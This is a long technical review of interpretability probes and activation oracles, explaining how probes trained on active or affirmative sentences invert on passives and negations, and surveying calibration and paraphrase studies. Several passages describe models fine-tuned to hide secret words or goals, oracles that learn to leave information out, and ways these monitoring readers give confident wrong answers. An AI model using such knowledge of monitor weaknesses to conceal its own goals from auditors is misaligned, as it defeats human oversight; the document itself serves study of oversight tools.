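Suppose a researcher wants a probe for whether the doctor is the agent of a sentence, and trains it only on actives such as "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer treated the doctor". In every active sentence of this kind the agent is the first noun. Let r be +1 if the doctor is the agent and −1 if the doctor is the patient, and let q be +1 if the doctor comes first and −1 if second. If both leave a linear trace in the activation at the end of the sentence, then

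a ≈ μ + r t_R + q t_F,

with t_R for role and t_F for being the first noun. In actives r = q, and the probe learns t_R + t_F. In passives that name both people r = −q, and the projection becomes r(|t_R|² − |t_F|²).

With |t_R| = 1 and |t_F| = 1.5, the probe correctly scores "The doctor treated the lawyer" +3.25 and "The lawyer treated the doctor" −3.25. It scores "The doctor was treated by the lawyer" +1.25 and "The lawyer was treated by the doctor" −1.25, wrongly classifying the patient as the agent in both. Although its weights include t_R, the probe classifies the first noun as the agent in all four sentences. This happens whenever t_F is longer than t_R.

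The token at which the probe reads the sentence also matters. At the word "doctor", the model has processed only "The doctor" in both "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer". The activations are identical, so any probe must give both sentences the same score, although the correct answers differ. A probe that reads at the noun's own token can be right on at most three of the four sentences in the family, however much it is trained. Reading at the final token removes this limit.

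The language model may handle the passive well while a probe on its activations gets it backwards. Dawlah and colleagues report one model's answers for this family. After each sentence, they asked who had treated someone and compared the probabilities of "doctor" and "lawyer" as the next word. The model preferred the right person in all four cases. The log of the ratio of the "doctor" probability to the "lawyer" probability rises by about 10.3 on average when the doctor is the one treating rather than the one treated, but by only about 0.9 when the doctor moves from second place to first. Role therefore affects the model's answers for this family more than ten times as much as position does. The proportion could be quite different in the activations at a given layer, which are what a probe reads.

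Evidence conflicts on how strongly activations carry role. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studied sentence representations in four language models and found little sign of role in any subset of hidden units, although some attention heads tracked role regardless of syntax. Such a weak sign of role in the hidden units would mean a short t_R, the condition under which a probe trained on actives inverts. Dawlah and colleagues trained linear probes on all their constructions together, using three models of 12 to 27 billion parameters. The probes identified role from the final token with 98 to 99% accuracy, on sentences in which position alone gives no clue. This shows that role is readable at the final token, but it gives no estimate of t_F, because no probe was trained on one construction alone.

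An older paper, *Deep Subjecthood* (2021), describes the closest experiment to the imagined probe. Classifiers were trained on multilingual BERT to tell the subjects of transitive verbs from their objects, then tested on the subjects of passives, as in "The lawyer was chased by a cat". A classifier that relied on grammar alone would label this lawyer a subject, and one that relied on meaning would lean towards object. The classifiers depended largely on meaning, but not only on the noun's role in the event. Animate nouns were about 16% more likely to be classified as agents, and nouns in a case typical of agents about 15% more likely, even after controlling for role. Real training sentences therefore contain more than two features that agree with the label, and a probe can rely partly on each.

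English passives also reverse the order of the nouns and add "was" and "by" at the same time. *ROLECUE* includes German, Turkish and Japanese sentences that use case endings or particles to show who acts. The patient can come first in these languages without a passive verb, which helps separate the effect of word order from that of the passive form.

A score below chance does not prove this mechanism. When Dawlah and colleagues trained on two pairs of nouns and tested on a third, their final-token probe's accuracy fell to 28%. They attribute this to the probing set-up, because it happened with every part of the activation they tried. A probe at the end of a sentence about a driver and a passenger cannot determine which of the two the label refers to. That would explain a score near chance, but not one as low as 28%.

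### What the equation leaves out

The equation is a linear approximation to averages. Its two directions leave up to 40% of the truth-related variance unexplained, and they account for only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations. Some of the remaining variance is specific to single topics. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions, a straight boundary could still separate true from false statements about cities, but a direction learned from what was left did not carry over to other topics. A probe trained only on cities can therefore learn a third direction, besides t_G and t_P, that doesn't help with other topics.

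Grammar also does not always predict the value of p. In LLaMA3-8B, number comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" are affirmative, yet true and false ones separate only along t_G. The equation fits them if p is 0, but it does not allow that value. Bürger and colleagues conclude that the model does not always classify a statement as affirmative or negated, and they claim only that truth takes up at least two dimensions. They leave open how a model's answers change if someone alters its activations along the two directions.

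The lengths and angles of t_G and t_P also change from layer to layer, so a measurement at layer 12 predicts little about layer 20. To measure them at any layer, a researcher needs labelled statements of both polarities. Affirmative statements alone are not enough, however many there are, because τ and τp are equal in every one of them. A probe along t_G, a probe along t_P and a probe along their sum can all sort held-out affirmative statements almost perfectly, so a researcher cannot tell which of the three the training has produced by changing the loss or the random split.

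## Why is the reader confident when it is wrong?

A probe's confidence depends on how far an activation lies from the probe's boundary along the direction w, not on how closely the activation resembles the training data. The boundary is the set of points where the logit is 0, and the distance from it to an activation a is |w·a + b| / |w|. An activation can therefore be far from every training example and still produce a confidence of 99% if it is far enough from the boundary.

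Training fits p to the probability that a statement is true, given that its activation comes from the affirmative statements in the training set. The formula has only two outcomes, "true" and "false", and none for "unlike anything in training", so the two probabilities add up to 1 even when the activation comes from a negated statement.

The length of w also affects confidence. Doubling w and b leaves the boundary in place but doubles every logit, so a confidence of 88% becomes 98%. If a boundary separates the training statements perfectly, larger weights always lower the first part of the loss, and only the penalty on large weights keeps the logits from growing. In layers where a probe sorts affirmative statements almost perfectly, its confidence therefore depends partly on the penalty the researcher chose.

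### From projections to probabilities

In the two-direction equation of Bürger and colleagues, with |t_G| = 1 and |t_P| = 1.5, the average true affirmative statement has a projection of +3.25 and the average true negated one −1.25. Multiplying a projection by a scale gives a logit. The right scale follows from the same bell-curve scatter as before, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The projections of affirmative statements then have averages of +m and −m and a variance of s². If half the statements are true, the correct logit for a projection x is

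2mx / s² = 2x,

because m and s² both equal |w|², which is 3.25 here. With a scale of 2, the four average statements come out as follows:

| Statement | Projection | Logit | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | +3.25 | +6.5 | true | 99.8% |
| False, affirmative | −3.25 | −6.5 | false | 99.8% |
| True, negated | −1.25 | −2.5 | false | 92% |
| False, negated | +1.25 | +2.5 | true | 92% |

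On affirmative statements, the probe is right 96% of the time and its average confidence is also 96%, so it is calibrated on average. On negated statements, its accuracy falls to 24%, but its average confidence falls only to 89%. Someone tracking only average confidence would see a 7-point drop when accuracy had fallen by 72 points.

These percentages come from the equation. Most studies of negation report accuracy or AUROC but not confidence. One exception is Levinstein and Herrmann's study, in which a probe trained without labels was almost certain about nearly every sentence but right about only 57% of them.

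### When the whole construction shifts

A probe can also be confidently wrong while still scoring true statements above false ones. If t_P has a length of only 0.5, the average negated statement has a logit of +1.5 when true and −1.5 when false. But these logits don't include the common shift that the word "not" can cause in all negated statements.

Suppose the new sentence construction adds 4 to every logit. The average true statement now has a logit of 5.5 and the average false one 2.5, so the probe classifies both as true, with confidences of 99.6% and 92%. The true statement still has the higher logit, and a cut-off at 4 would separate the two.

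The next table compares this failure with the inversion and with the case in between, where t_G and t_P are equally long and the probe cannot separate true statements from false ones. All rows include the scatter of individual statements, so the AUROC in the last row is 0.83 instead of 1.

| Failure on negated statements | Length of t_P | AUROC | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
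| Inverted order | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| Lost order | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Shifted threshold (+4) | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.92 |

Average confidence is high in every row and highest where the probe orders the statements best. Accuracy is enough to identify the inversion, but it is similar for a probe that can no longer order the statements and one that only needs a new cut-off. AUROC distinguishes all three cases, although computing it requires labelled statements of the new construction.

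### What recalibration can repair

Moving the threshold fixes the third failure. Subtracting 4 from every logit raises accuracy from 0.56 to 0.75 and lowers average confidence to 0.83. The shift can be estimated from unlabelled statements if half of them are true, because their average logit is then 4, halfway between the averages for true statements (5.5) and false ones (2.5). If nine in ten are true, however, the average is 5.2, and a cut-off there would reject many of the true statements.

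Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, T. With T = 5, the logit of −2.5 for a true negated statement becomes −0.5, and the probe's confidence in its wrong verdict falls from 92% to 62%. Dividing by a positive number never changes a logit's sign, so accuracy does not change. Confidence in a two-way verdict cannot fall below 50%, so no temperature can calibrate an inverted probe with 24% accuracy. For a probe that no longer separates true statements from false ones, a very high temperature brings confidence down to its accuracy of 50%, but every output is then close to 0.5 and the probe is useless.

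Researchers usually choose T on labelled data like the training data. In the example, the probe is already calibrated on affirmative statements, so the best T for them is 1 and the procedure would change nothing. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a similar finding by Ovadia and colleagues that the calibration of other classifiers gets worse under dataset shift, even where they keep some of their accuracy.

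Platt scaling fits both a multiplier and an offset to labelled examples, and the multiplier may be negative. When fitted to labelled negated statements, the best multiplier for the inverted probe is about −0.38. It reverses the order of the scores, raises accuracy from 24% to 76% and makes average confidence match accuracy. The same multiplier would also reverse the verdicts on affirmative statements, so the user has to know which construction each statement has.

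Adjusting a probe's scores cannot restore a ranking that the probe has lost. For example, *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports on probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Correct and incorrect answers partly separate when a probe's training and test data match, but largely stop separating when the probe was trained on a different task. Linear probes trained and tested on each dataset separately can still do well, so a different direction works where the original one fails.

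Probes tested on medical questions showed a problem similar to the shifted threshold. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes on 16 combinations of a language model and a register, or style of language. The probes ranked correct statements above incorrect ones, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated, with a mean expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.341. ECE, the usual measure, sorts outputs into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving fuller bins more weight. A perfectly calibrated probe has an ECE of 0. Platt scaling reduced the mean to 0.135, but 15 of the 16 combinations stayed above 0.05, the conventional limit for good calibration.

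For one language model, the best cut-off ranged from 0.04 in one register to 1.00 in another, so a threshold from the first register would be almost meaningless in the second. The probes' most confident errors also fall into three recurring patterns, one of which the study labels negation rejection. This suggests that negation causes confident errors in practice too, though the study mainly compared registers.

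### Do neural-network probes have the same problem?

A more flexible probe does not become less confident just because an input is unfamiliar. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large class of neural networks becomes more confident far from the training data. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region the raw score of every class is a linear function of the input.

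The proof multiplies an input x by a growing number α. Once α is large enough, αx stays in a single region. There the gap between the scores of two classes grows in proportion to α, so the confidence in the leading class approaches 100%. This holds for almost every x, as long as no two classes have scores with identical slopes in any region. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine that happening in a normally trained network. A linear probe is the simplest case, with one region that covers the whole space.

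The result also explains why adjusting the outputs does not fix overconfidence far from the training data. Neither temperature scaling nor rejecting low-confidence answers detects these inputs, because the confidence is high. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, which compute their scores from the distances between an input and the training examples. Far from all the examples, every term in those scores shrinks to nearly 0 and the probabilities become almost equal, or about 50% each for two classes. High confidence far from the training data therefore depends on the type of classifier.

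The theorem assumes an unbounded input space, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values are bounded. It also doesn't specify how far from the training data an input must be, and a negated statement may be close to that data. In the example with |t_P| = 1.5, after subtracting each set's average, the average true negated statement lies at a distance of 2 from the average false affirmative statement and 3 from the average true one. A reader that classified statements by resemblance would therefore also tend to classify it as false. Measuring distance from the training data helps with unfamiliar inputs, but it can miss an inversion that occurs close to familiar ones.

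Small neural networks can also be worse calibrated than logistic regression on ordinary test data. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared probes that predict whether an answer is correct, using 600 training and 400 test examples per domain. Averaged over five open models, logistic regression was the best calibrated, and networks with one or two hidden layers had substantially higher calibration error in every domain. The paper attributes this mainly to overfitting on so few examples, so larger training sets might narrow the gap.

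### How an activation oracle works

An activation oracle answers in words, so it has no boundary from which to measure a distance. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, build one from a copy of the model they want to study. They run a text through the original model and record activations v from one of its layers. Then they write a prompt that contains the layer's number, one placeholder token for each recorded activation, and a question such as "Is this statement true?". After the oracle's second layer, they add each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

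h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

This rescales v to the length of h, so the oracle receives the direction of the recorded activation but not its length. Training then adjusts a small set of added weights until the oracle's written answers match the correct ones.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. In some, the oracle answers questions about the hidden instructions behind a conversation. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing classification tasks. In the rest, it predicts the words before or after the recorded activations. The oracles could then answer questions about models that had been given secrets through special training, though none of the training activations came from such models. But the training did not teach the oracles to express uncertainty, and Karvonen and colleagues note that they often answer even when their confidence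 is low.

A user can get a confidence figure from an oracle in several ways. The simplest is to ask for one in words. The user can also take the probability that the oracle assigns to the tokens of its answer, or ask the same question many times with some randomness and measure the share of the most common answer. These figures can differ greatly. When one oracle had to identify the hidden word "blue", its stated confidence was 100% for both a correct answer and an incorrect one, while the agreement between samples was 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one.

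### A calibration test with secret words

That example comes from Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*. They compared five methods of measuring confidence on four oracles, built on Qwen and Gemma models of 8 to 27 billion parameters. For each oracle, they used 20 copies of the same model, each fine-tuned to hint at one secret word without naming it. They ran 100 prompts through every copy and asked the oracle about the secret word in three different wordings, giving 6,000 samples for each method on each oracle. The activations are the oracle's only information about the word, so without them no method could be right more than one time in twenty.

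Besides the three methods above, they tested two that restrict the answer. In one, they asked for confidence on a scale from "very low" to "very high" and used the probability of "very high". In the other, forced choice, they scored the 20 candidate words directly, took the highest-scoring one as the answer and used its share of the total probability as the confidence. The table gives the lowest and highest values among the four oracles. AUROC is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than an incorrect one.

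| Kind of confidence | Accuracy of the answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement over 20 samples, temperature 1 | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Forced choice | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

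The confidence number an oracle writes is useless for judging whether its answer is right. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" for almost every sample, and on Qwen3.6-27B the number was higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones. Yet the same oracles do carry information about their own reliability, which researchers can detect by comparing the probabilities of fixed labels instead of letting the oracle write freely. Torrielli and colleagues suggest that the oracles inherit chat models' tendency to write high confidence whatever the evidence.

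Forced choice improves the answers as well as the confidence. When the oracle's free-text answer is wrong, it is almost always a generic word like "secret" or "password", or blank, rather than another secret word. In 32 to 48% of these cases, the oracle picks the right word under forced choice. Generic words take probability away from the secret word in free text, and a list of candidates excludes them. An auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal doesn't have such a list.

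As with probes, recalibration works less well on cases unlike those used to fit it. Torrielli and colleagues fitted several calibrators on half of the data and tested them on the other half. On Qwen3-8B, with a random split, Platt scaling lowered the ECE of the answer-token probability from 0.26 to 0.02. When they fitted it on ten of the secret words and tested it on the other ten, the ECE fell only from 0.17 to 0.13. For agreement between samples, the ECE on new words rose from 0.06 to 0.09. The oracles' accuracy varies by an order of magnitude from one secret word to another, so a correction that fits some words does not fit the rest. A new sentence construction could cause the same problem, but they did not test this.

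A low ECE after recalibration can also be misleading. On the random split, Platt scaling reduced the written number's ECE on Qwen3-8B to 0.009, even though the number barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A score that always equals the overall accuracy is well calibrated, but it can't help anyone choose which answers to trust.

### Training that rewards guessing

The training data may partly explain the reader's confidence. Karvonen and colleagues took their questions about hidden instructions from LatentQA, an earlier dataset. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) argues that the activations often do not contain the answers to LatentQA's questions. When an oracle is trained to give a specific answer but lacks the information to work it out, it can lower its training loss only by guessing, and the loss does not reward it for declining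 to answer.

They replaced LatentQA with questions about the model's own reasoning. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, splits a chain of reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part that should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. This one change raised the average score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and made answers more specific.

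The evidence that the new dataset reduces guessing is weaker. Hallucination initially got worse with it, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to the oracle making more specific claims. Hallucination fell only as they added further changes, such as activations from several layers and a stronger injection. Their experiment shows that the new dataset is better overall, but it doesn't establish that unanswerable questions caused the overconfidence.

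Bauer and colleagues also found a shifted threshold in an oracle. Oracles built on Qwen models tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. When the original oracle had to detect flattery of the user from a model's reasoning, its accuracy was 0.50, which looks like chance. But the difference between its logits for "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83, so the logits contained information about flattery that the default answer hid.

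One filter kept only the free-text answers on which at least 80% of ten samples agreed. In the secret-word game, this raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3% but kept only 19.4% of the items. Agreement measures how stable an answer is, so it would not catch an oracle that gives the same wrong answer every time.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports such default answers. It asked an oracle whether a model was going to recommend walking or driving to a car wash. On activations from unrelated texts about philosophy or recipes, the oracle answered "drive" in 19 of 23 cases. The wording of the question also mattered greatly. The oracle identified a recommendation to walk in 11 of 16 cases when the question named both options, but in only 2 of 16 when it asked openly what the model would answer. The samples are small, but the comparison is clean because both questions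 were asked on the same activations.

Training can also teach an oracle to leave information out of its answers. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on the activations of models that were hiding a word. For models that had trained only on the word game and gave cooperative hints, an ordinary oracle named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different word and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same word. A linear probe could still find the word in the oracle's own activations, so the oracle had the information but left it out of its answer. The differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse all questions about the word.

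Natural language autoencoders, another kind of reader, describe an activation in free text. A second model tries to reconstruct the activation from the description, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the claims in these descriptions against the original text. In all four released versions, the text contradicted or did not support more than 75% of the claims. When they retrained such readers on three models, unsupported claims and writing faults became more common as reconstruction improved. Yet a separate language model given only the descriptions still answered 79 to 86% of classification questions about the source texts correctly. A detailed, fluent description can therefore contain real information about an activation along with many invented details,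 and its style does not show which details are invented.

### Have researchers tested oracles on a held-out construction?

None of these studies did so. Karvonen and colleagues held out whole classification datasets and used models with new secrets. Torrielli and colleagues, like Bersia and Gaintseva, varied the secret word, and Jo varied the question. Lek and colleagues come closest to testing who did what to whom. They compare descriptions of pairs such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and find that training makes the descriptions better at telling closely related texts apart. But both sentences are active, so the first-noun shortcut would give the right answer for both.

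Such a test could use Dawlah and colleagues' sentence families, which cross role with position. They read the activations with probes and with methods that project them onto the model's vocabulary, and suggest a comparison with natural language autoencoders for future work.

A strict test is harder to set up for an oracle because its million training examples include ordinary web text and conversations, in which passives and negations are common. Holding out a construction means removing it from that data. This variety might also protect an oracle from the failure, since few shortcuts give the right answer across so many kinds of sentence. But most of that text only trains the oracle to predict neighbouring words. The questions about a property such as truth may use a much narrower range of constructions, and the studies do not report that range.

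## Does the failure extend beyond negation?

The two-feature equation suggests that rewording a statement should reduce a truth probe's performance less than negating it does. A paraphrase of "The city of Bhopal is in India" changes neither the truth of the statement nor the association between Bhopal and India, so the two signals still agree. A collapse in a probe's AUROC on paraphrases would suggest that the probe had learned something tied to the original words.

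### Two paraphrase tests with opposite results

Two studies tested whether the failure extends beyond negation using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, found that probe performance fell almost to chance. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found that it hardly fell.

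Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five open models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The probe's task was to classify which version an activation came from. On the original questions, its AUROC at the best layer was at least 0.9997 in every model. Zolfaghari then reworded 106 held-out questions in three ways: replacing words, restructuring the sentence, and translating it into another language and back. The AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 for every model and every kind of rewording.

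Cho and colleagues had one model read correct and incorrect answers, each in its original form and in four versions with a lead-in, such as "To be precise," or "Simply put,". They trained a probe on original answers and tested it on the reworded answers to other questions. Its AUROC was 0.998 in training and 0.926 in the test, which they describe as a loss of 7.2%. Most of this drop comes from the change of questions, since probes on the same model score about 0.94 on original answers to unseen questions. The lead-ins therefore lowered the score by between 0.01 and 0.02, which is within the margin of error.

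| | Zolfaghari | Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Five, with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, in two fine-tuned versions each | Qwen2-7B |
| Label | Which version produced the activation | Whether the answer is correct |
| Activation | Average over all tokens | Last token |
| Rewording | New words, new structure or back-translation of the question | Lead-in before the answer |
| AUROC, original wording | 0.9997 or more | About 0.94 |
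| AUROC, new wording | 0.52–0.59 | 0.926 |

Some of the rewordings change the text much more than others. A lead-in leaves the answer unchanged, so the text still ends with the same words, which is where Cho and colleagues read the activation. Their probe tolerated a change of introduction, but this doesn't show that it would tolerate a change of construction. Zolfaghari changed the question and averaged activations over all tokens, so every altered word affected the probe's input.

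However, Zolfaghari's probe may have failed because of a change in the fine-tuned models rather than the wording. After losing the original computing environment, Zolfaghari ran the paraphrase test on fine-tuned versions whose LoRA settings may differ from those in the main experiment. Zolfaghari reports no score for these versions on the original questions. If the probe was trained on activations from one pair of versions and tested on activations from another, it could fail even without rewording.

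A control experiment in the same study makes this a serious possibility. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each model on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could tell them apart with an AUROC of at least 0.99 from the first layer onwards. Fine-tuning therefore leaves a strong trace whatever the data. The direction of this trace barely overlaps with the one that separates the "honest" and "dishonest" versions, but removing it still worsened the honesty probe's log loss by 4 to 23%. Probes on the models before fine-tuning reached an AUROC of only 0.72 to 0.84, so much of the near-perfect separation comes from the fine-tuning.

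The scores also suggest that the rewording did not cause the collapse. Within each model, the three kinds of rewording give AUROCs less than 0.02 apart, although replacing a few words is a much smaller change than translating a whole question twice. The probes also had AUROCs of 0.91 to 1.00 on MMLU, a set of exam questions on subjects from philosophy to college physics. A probe that handles new questions about physics seems unlikely to fail when a few words change in a question of the kind it was trained on. Scoring the model versions from the paraphrase test on the original questions would show whether the rewording was responsible. Without that score, the collapse is weak evidence about paraphrase. It is also weak evidence about truth probes, because the label here is the model version.

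### An inversion without a "not"

Cho and colleagues also report a failure that looks more like the one on negation. On HaluEval, a dataset whose items each combine a question, a passage and an answer, probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.47, which is below chance. A new probe trained and tested on HaluEval reached 0.99, so the activations did contain the information needed for the task.

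Cho and colleagues attribute the failure to the two probes' directions being almost perpendicular (the absolute cosine similarity is 0.08). They interpret the low AUROC as a sign that the information is present but lies along another direction. This explains why the probe fails, but not why it tends to score correct answers lower than incorrect ones, which is what an AUROC of 0.18 means. If the correct and incorrect answers in HaluEval differed only at right angles to the probe's direction, the AUROC would be about 0.5. A small overlap between the directions can be enough to reverse the scores if the activations vary little along the probe's direction.

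In terms of the two-feature equation, some feature seems to agree with correctness in TruthfulQA and oppose it in HaluEval, though Cho and colleagues did not identify one. The result shows that an inversion can occur without a "not", but because the two datasets also differ in topic, source and format, it can't show that sentence construction alone produces one.

Most changes of dataset had a milder effect. On three other sets of questions and claims, the probes trained on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the language model. Probes refitted on the individual datasets scored between 0.61 and 0.96. So the original probes usually scored near chance on data where a different probe could still find the information.

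### When the probe trains on the altered text

A probe can also score low on altered text because the activations contain less of the information. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* by training and testing their probes on the same kind of altered text. A mismatch between training and test therefore cannot explain a fall in AUROC.

They altered true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, an unusual word order, negation, and machine translation into French and Spanish. The word order imitates Yoda from *Star Wars*, as in "Much to learn, you still have." To measure how unusual each version was, they used its perplexity, which for a text of N tokens u₁ to u_N is

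exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)).

A statement's perplexity is high when the language model assigns low probabilities to its tokens. Haller and colleagues confirmed that for OLMo, whose training data are public, perplexity closely tracks how rare a statement's word sequences are in those data.

Haller and colleagues tested ten models on four datasets, including the one by Azaria and Mitchell. On the original statements in that dataset, the linear and neural-network probes for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as typos, punctuation and Yoda word order made the text more unusual. It also fell on the other datasets, most steeply on MMLU. They summarise each decline as the slope of AUROC against perplexity. These slopes can be compared, but they don't translate directly into points of AUROC.

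Translating the statements hardly raised their perplexity but lowered the neural-network probe's AUROC more than their perplexity would predict. Some of that drop could come from translation errors, since a mistranslated statement may no longer match its label.

Negation did not worsen the neural-network probe's performance. Haller and colleagues therefore attribute the failures that Levinstein and Herrmann found on negated statements to the trained probe, not to the model's representation. The comparison involves two different models, the older being LLaMA 30b, but Vicidomini's experiment supports the same conclusion.

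Typos and negation cause different failures. A probe trained on plain statements may do badly on both, but new training data fixes only the negation failure. With typos, even a probe trained on misspelled text does worse than one trained and tested on clean text.

Haller and colleagues go further and argue that the model's knowledge is brittle. They selected MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly and found that the probes' AUROC declined about as steeply on these as on the whole set. But the model had answered the original questions, not the altered ones, so its ability to answer may have declined at the same rate as the probes' AUROC. Consistent with this, when they asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each statement was true and used the probabilities of its answers, performance declined more steeply (slope −0.64) than with the linear probe (−0.43). A typo can also obscure what a statement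 claims, for example by making a city's name unrecognisable, and even a robust representation could not make up for that.

Larger models were not more robust with the neural-network probe. Llama 3.1 70B had the steepest decline and Gemma-3 4B the shallowest. Model size helped slightly when Haller and colleagues used the model's own answers instead. The probe results contrast with those for negation, where Bao and colleagues had their best results on a 70-billion-parameter model, though they measured transfer from plain to negated statements.

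### Who chopped whom

The closest tests of grammatical role used older models. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald, 2022) trained small neural networks as probes to distinguish subjects from objects in BERT and GPT-2. It used ordinary English sentences for training, with 864 nouns in each role. The words alone often reveal the roles in such sentences. For example, a reader who sees only the words "chef", "chopped" and "onion" can guess that the chef is the subject. A probe can therefore learn which kinds of noun are usually subjects instead of which noun is the subject in a given sentence.

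To separate the two, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained one probe on the embeddings, before any layer had added context. They called a noun prototypical if this probe gave its actual role, and non-prototypical otherwise. They then trained a separate probe at each layer. For prototypical nouns, the probes were accurate at every layer. For non-prototypical nouns, the early probes relied mostly on the word itself, and accuracy rose gradually through the first half of the layers. Most nouns are prototypical, so average accuracy over all nouns is high at every layer and hides the early failure. The layer matters here much as it does for negation in Poulis and colleagues' results.

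A second experiment tested the probes on real sentences and on versions with the subject and object swapped, such as "The onion chopped the chef". Both versions contain the same words, so only word order can show who did what. Probes from higher layers classified both versions with high accuracy, although their training data contained no artificially swapped sentences.

The swap breaks the link between vocabulary and role, but position still predicts role because both versions are active and the subject normally comes first in each. A probe that used the first-noun shortcut would therefore pass the test. A probe on GPT-2 has to rely on the noun's place near the start of the clause, because GPT-2, unlike BERT, has processed only "The onion" when it computes the activation at "onion".

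Papadimitriou and colleagues tried to rule out a simple effect of position by training and testing probes on scrambled sentences, in which no word moved more than two places. On non-prototypical nouns, these probes did no better than chance, so a noun's approximate position is not enough to classify it correctly. But in "The chef chopped the onion", moves of up to two places can put "onion" before "chef", so the scrambling sometimes reverses the order of the nouns. The original probes could still have relied on that order.

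Passives are the better test because their subject comes first but isn't the agent. The multilingual BERT classifiers in *Deep Subjecthood*, one for each of 24 languages, were trained without passives. At layer 10, they separated ordinary subjects from objects well and transferred to other languages with an average accuracy of 83%. They also classified most subjects of verbs without an object, such as "The lawyer laughed", as subjects. But their probabilities for passive subjects were spread around the middle of the range.

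Whether this counts as a failure depends on which property the researcher wants to read. Grammatical subjecthood and role in the event give the same labels in active sentences, so the training data cannot favour either one. They give different labels for passive subjects, and the classifiers' outputs fell between the two, which means the classifiers would be unreliable for reading either property. The published distribution doesn't show how confident they were about individual nouns, because it shows averages for pairs of languages, and an average near 0.5 can come from outputs that are all near 0.5 or from a mixture of outputs near 0 and 1.

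BERT and GPT-2 are far smaller and older than current models, and a model that represents role better might give a different result. Dawlah and colleagues trained probes on all the constructions together, and these probes identified role almost perfectly in newer models. Their scores are therefore upper limits for a probe trained on only one construction.

### Changes that a frozen probe survived

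Some probes keep working when their input changes. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) uses probes to detect a language model's mistakes in a memory task. The prompt pairs eight nouns with eight action words, followed by distracting text and a question about which action belongs to one of the nouns. A linear probe predicts the answer from the model's activation at the end of the question. The score for the model's answer is the probe's confidence, made negative if the probe disagrees with that answer. A low score suggests a mistake.

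They compared this score with the model's own confidence, measured as the gap between its two highest logits. For six models, they trained the probe once, froze it and changed the prompts. The table gives the average gain in AUROC over the model's own confidence.

| Change after training | Average gain in AUROC | Models with a gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.120 | 6 of 6 |
| New nouns and action words | 0.110 | 6 of 6 |
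| New distracting prose | 0.104 | 6 of 6 |
| New amount of distraction | 0.086 | 6 of 6 |
| New words and new prose | 0.074 | 5 of 6 |
| New amount and new prose | 0.073 | 5 of 6 |

The average gain for the three single changes is 0.100, so the frozen probe keeps most of its advantage. With two changes at once, one model, OLMoE-1B-7B, shows losses of 0.081 and 0.149 instead of a gain. This model also has the smallest gain without any change.

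These figures measure the probe's advantage over the model's confidence, not how well the probe performs by itself. If a change made both worse, the gap could stay the same. The result for new action words is also hard to interpret, because the probe chooses from a fixed list of action words and Ravulapalli and colleagues don't explain how it handles words outside the list. More importantly, the question has the same construction in all the tests they describe. The experiment is good evidence that a probe can still work with new vocabulary and new surrounding text, but it doesn't test other ways of asking the question.

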